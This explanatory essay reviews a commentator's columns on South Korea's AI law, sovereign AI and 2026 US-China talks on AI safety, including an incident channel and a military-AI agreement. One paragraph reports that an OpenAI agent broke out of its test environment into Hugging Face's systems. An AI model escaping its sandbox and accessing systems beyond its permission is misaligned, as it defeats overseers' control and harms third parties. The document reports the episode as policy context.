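Start-ups dislike the act because they cannot tell what it requires. The Startup Alliance, which represents them, complains of vague language, and an editorial in the Korean newspaper Financial News says the definition of high-impact AI is open to interpretation. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, praises the act for joining strategy, promotion and regulation in one law, but warns that its "blunt regulatory mandates" could undo the benefits. The Star reports that some Korean start-ups are expanding to Japan because they find it more predictable. That gives Mikitani's argument some support, though these are only a few companies, and they are opening offices abroad rather than leaving Korea.

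Other critics think the law hardly regulates AI. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min read the draft of the government's detailed rules in September 2025 and concluded that they favor industry so heavily that the regulatory part became "largely symbolic". An activist interviewed in Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *AI Governance and Information Rights* says the science ministry shut civil society out of the drafting. Campaigners also want stronger protection from AI-generated pornography and child abuse material, according to Macao News' *Disagreements emerge over South Korea’s ‘world-first’ AI law* (2026). They have a point, since labeling a pornographic video as fake does little to help the woman it depicts.

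The recruitment example shows another gap. The employer who buys the software is its user, so the notice goes to the employer rather than the applicant. Under the act, people affected by AI should in principle be able to get an explanation, but there is no fine for failing to give one to a rejected applicant.

Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, presents the two complaints as "effectively unregulated" and "detrimental to competitiveness". Both can be true, because a small company has to pay a lawyer to find out whether its product is high-impact even if it is never fined, while a large one can treat a $20,400 fine as a minor expense. Clearer definitions and heavier penalties for serious breaches would answer much of both complaints. Six months after the act took effect, the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) still found problems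 in putting it into practice.

South Korea doesn't have a better reputation than Japan for having a binding law, either. Herald Business reports that in the 2026 edition of an index by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research group, Japan stayed in the top tier and South Korea dropped to the second for the first time. One reason was that Japan had signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights.

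### Is sovereign AI futile?

Thorbecke's criticism of Seoul is about sovereign AI, a government's effort to put AI models and computing under national control. Her column on the subject first appeared in the Straits Times in September 2025 as *Is Asia's sovereign AI push an exercise in futility?* (2025). Bloomberg issued a corrected version on 10 October, *Asia’s Sovereign AI Push Could Prove Futile* (2025).

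Thorbecke takes seriously governments' reasons for wanting their own AI models. They want control over technology that their armies, hospitals and banks will use, and worry that foreign models will spread foreign values. She notes, for example, that ChatGPT uses "Sea of Japan" where Seoul prefers "East Sea". Many smaller countries also don't want to choose between American and Chinese companies. But building a foundation model takes billions of dollars, scarce chips and rare engineers, and only a handful of companies have succeeded. South Korea has five companies competing to build one that can match the American and Chinese leaders. Thorbecke calls this a gamble and expects it to use up money and talent "for a largely symbolic payoff".

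Her most vivid example in the Taipei Times reprint is Egune AI, a Mongolian company. Badral Sanlig founded it because foreign chatbots handled Mongolian poorly and the market was too small for anyone to fix them. Its first model, in 2023, wrote good Mongolian poetry but had almost no other knowledge. A much larger successor handles local culture well, but the company struggles to buy Nvidia's chips, has about 20,000 daily users and hasn't yet worked out how to make a profit. Nvidia profits from every country that tries to build its own AI. Thorbecke wants governments to pay for specialized tools in areas such as health care and finance, and to run foreign models on local computers. She argues that the countries that gained most from past technological revolutions were often those that used an invention best, regardless of who invented it.

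Orlowski, a researcher in Singapore, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Sovereignty Trap*, where he warns Southeast Asian governments not to value possessing AI above controlling it. Even Mikitani, who builds Japanese-language models, calls "digital sovereignty" counterproductive.

Security is the best argument on the other side, and Chatham House calls it a pressing reason for most countries to invest in their own AI. A foreign supplier can cut off a ministry that depends on it, either by choice or on orders from the supplier's government. This risk became easier to picture in 2026, when Anthropic launched its newest models and then withdrew them. Asia Tech Review's *Anthropic puts sovereign AI on Asia's agenda* says governments and companies across the region learned from the episode what "sovereign AI" means.

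Thorbecke's advice to run models locally partly answers this objection, because nobody can switch off a model that a hospital in Seoul has downloaded onto its own machines. But the developers of the most capable models don't let anyone download them, and the best downloadable models are Chinese, which brings back the worry about foreign values. A Korean model that trails the leaders could still be worth having as a reserve for the army or the civil service. It would need to be good enough for those jobs, which is a much lower standard than Seoul set for its five companies.

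## Does she think the United States and China can cooperate on AI safety?

Thorbecke thinks they can if their goals are modest. In her column of 10 September 2026, she argues that official talks would succeed if each government learned what the other fears about AI and how it is addressing those fears. She doesn't ask the two sides to trust each other or to negotiate a package deal. She also wants them to keep the talks separate from their economic dispute, so that neither can trade a promise about AI safety for lower tariffs or better access to chips.

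Washington and Beijing were then about to hold their first official talks on AI safety in two years. They had agreed to the talks at a May summit in Beijing, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

### Self-interest instead of trust

A government that can't see its rival's precautions is likely to assume there are none, which gives it an excuse to speed up. Thorbecke quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects uninformed leaders on both sides to "assume the worst" about each other. Sheehan also expects self-interest to drive their decisions on safety. She therefore thinks trust is unnecessary, because neither government wants an AI system it can't control. In October she added that Xi Jinping has a particular interest in maintaining order.

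Former American officials make a similar case to Washington, telling Chow that the talks would give the United States insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade Americans, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say as little as possible.

Knowing more about each other's progress could also make the race worse. In her October column, Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China is further along with AI that improves itself than many in the West realize. Thorbecke takes this as a sign of how little each side knows about the other. But an American official who learned it from the talks might well want the United States to move faster. Thorbecke could reply that ignorance is no safer, because a government that doesn't know what its rival is doing may prepare for something worse than the truth.

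She wants experts outside government to take part in the exchange too. In Track 1.5 talks, officials join these experts in a private capacity, and in Track 2 talks the experts meet without officials. By her count, Chinese and Western groups have held a dozen such discussions since 2023, a period that includes the two years without official talks. She wants many more. Researchers can compare technical details that regulators may struggle to follow. They can also speak without committing their governments, though this means they can't promise that a government will act.

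### Why Beijing suspects containment

Thorbecke believes Beijing already takes AI risks seriously. The harder task is persuading Chinese officials that "safety" is not another name for holding China back. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the talks that they could become a new attempt at containment. Washington has cited national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and could use AI safety in the same way. In July Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but also objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Thorbecke concludes that the two countries need guardrails both can accept, and that China won't simply adopt American rules.

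Independent evidence suggests that China takes the risks more seriously than it did. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that in February 2025 China launched a self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, and that it had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. The third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raises the question of whether it could exceed human control.

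The suspicion of containment has some basis too. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese official could fairly conclude from this that US safety policy is to stay ahead of China.

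### What Concordia AI's figures show

Thorbecke takes her figures from the annual report of Concordia AI, a research and consulting organization. Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the report on 14 July 2026. According to Thorbecke, Concordia finds that Chinese concern has moved from what AI systems can say to what they can do, as more of them act on their own. She also reports that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026.

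EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the counts behind that percentage as about 36 papers and 57, an increase of 58 per cent. Comparing two single months can mislead, since researchers often publish in bursts around conference deadlines, but the longer trend is also upward. Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months. If Concordia selected papers in the same way both times, output almost quadrupled in two years.

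This shows that more Chinese researchers work on the subject and are free to publish on it, but not that companies use their methods. Many of the research groups are at universities. More research also doesn't mean that models are getting safer. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that, according to its monitoring platform, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold.

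Thorbecke also criticizes Chinese companies, noting that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results alongside any release over the past year. She thinks Beijing should demand more from its own industry if it wants to help set global rules. The count is lenient, because a developer that published results for only one of its releases still counts among the five.

The research firm SemiAnalysis counted models instead of companies and got a much lower figure. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) says the firm reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021. It found published results for 31, only nine of which had them by launch day. This count may understate how often companies publish results now, since it starts before ChatGPT's release. Both counts measure disclosure, and a company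 may test a model thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish the results of an easy test.

DeepSeek has since gone further than most by commissioning Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November. Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek had no veto over the findings, and the two agreed on the fee in advance so it wouldn't depend on the results. These safeguards are sensible, but Concordia now earns money from a company whose disclosure record it may also have to judge.

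### How the danger looks from China

Thorbecke published a separate column, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, on 15 September, and Channel NewsAsia ran it as a commentary the next day. She discusses an essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, that doesn't mention human extinction. Chen most fears deepfakes and influence operations, followed by cyberattacks that make it easier to harvest personal data.

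Thorbecke sees room for cooperation on these nearer dangers. Her example is a flaw in WeChat, the app that more than a billion people use to chat, pay and run businesses. Calif, a California security company, used AI tools to create an attack that could take over an account in seconds, while the victim saw only an incoming call from a contact. Calif told Tencent, WeChat's owner, which quickly fixed the problem. She takes this as a sign that the two countries can share information about risks without first agreeing to slow down.

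The example is less encouraging than she suggests. Security researchers often report flaws to the company that owns the software, and the company wants to fix them. A laboratory whose model has misbehaved has much less reason to tell anyone, least of all a foreign rival. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thorbecke cites Hugging Face's chief executive, who sometimes wonders what would have happened if his company hadn't disclosed the attack. In both cases, the information came from someone other than the developer it might have embarrassed.

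She is as critical of Silicon Valley as of Chinese developers. American AI leaders say that competition with China leaves them no choice but to race, but she thinks the fiercest pressure comes from one another. She wants them to tone down their warnings of catastrophe if they don't intend to act on them. She calls "pace the frontier", the slogan of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "incredibly hollow", because few of its supporters seem to know what it means, though she credits Amodei with supporting greater openness. She thinks policymakers should demand that companies disclose risks when they see them, not months after an incident.

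In 2024 she looked for common ground in Chinese laws that Washington could learn from without talking to Beijing. In 2026 she wants the two countries to discuss catastrophic risks directly, though she would still start with dangers that are already visible.

### China's plan for a world AI organization

In addition to seeking talks with Washington, Beijing has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and backs two United Nations initiatives. The proposal's details and timetable were vague when Beijing made it in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. Thorbecke reports that Xi called for "consensus-based" rules at the BRICS summit in September 2026. She interprets this as a demand that the United States not decide the rules alone. She accepts that Beijing sees writing the rules as a source of geopolitical power.

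There is a case for being warier than she is. A new organization designed by China could increase China's influence over countries that already use its free models. China's idea of AI safety also includes control over speech. "Influence operations" that threaten social stability could include a dissident's satire as well as a foreign spy's forgery. If an international body adopted such a broad definition, governments could present censorship as compliance with a safety standard. Thorbecke says that Chinese concern has shifted from political content to what agents do, but Chinese rules on companion chatbots still require socialist values.

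This objection applies more to the proposed organization than to talks between the two governments. Officials can warn each other that an AI agent has broken into a power company without agreeing about free speech. But they would have a problem if one side wanted to report "disinformation" as an AI incident, so the definition of an incident matters. Countries left out of the talks may also find Beijing's offer of a seat attractive. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) complains that Europe and the rest of the world have no part in the conversation.

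### What happened to the talks

Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement on AI. They were right that there would be little agreement on limiting the technology, but the two governments did agree to keep talking. The first dialogue took place around 20 September during trade consultations in New York, where the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. After the visit, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a channel for such incidents and another round of talks in November.

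Thorbecke has doubts about the channel. During the spy-balloon crisis of 2023, the Pentagon called its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line and Beijing declined the call. She also objects that governments would use the channel only after something had gone wrong, and she would prefer companies and researchers to exchange information directly beforehand. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) offers a partial remedy, since officials who speak regularly are more likely to answer a crisis call.

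EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that in mid-November the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

| 2026 | AI safety | Trade and chips |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Leaders agree to start new talks | Leaders agree to set up a Board of Trade |
| About 20 September, New York | First AI dialogue | Eighth round of trade consultations, at the same meeting |
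| 23–25 September, Washington | Leaders agree on further talks and an incident channel | Leaders extend the trade truce to 10 January 2027 |
| 16 November | | United States tightens its chip restrictions, including on computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | Leaders agree to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | No new tariff deal |

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two governments held the dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. Bessent, who represents Washington in the trade consultations, also speaks for it on the AI dialogue.

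However, neither side has publicly made the trade Thorbecke feared most, a safety promise in exchange for a tariff cut or a chip licence. The United States tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but the leaders still reached an agreement on military AI. Bessent said that competition between the countries would not affect it. Sharing a mechanism with the trade talks helps the AI dialogue because those talks are frequent and involve senior officials. But if the truce collapses in January, the dialogue could lose its forum.

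The Shenzhen agreement goes further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but it is unclear how much further. In the interview that AsiaOne reports, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then spoke only of "major" military actions. A drone that chose its own target might violate the first version but not the second. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. That is a serious weakness by Thorbecke's standard, because the two sides gain no visibility from a promise they can't check.

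Trump also opposed global AI rules at the Shenzhen gathering, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent didn't mention a separate November round of the AI dialogue in his published remarks after the summit, so it is uncertain whether one took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The tariff cuts and the future of the truce are still unsettled.
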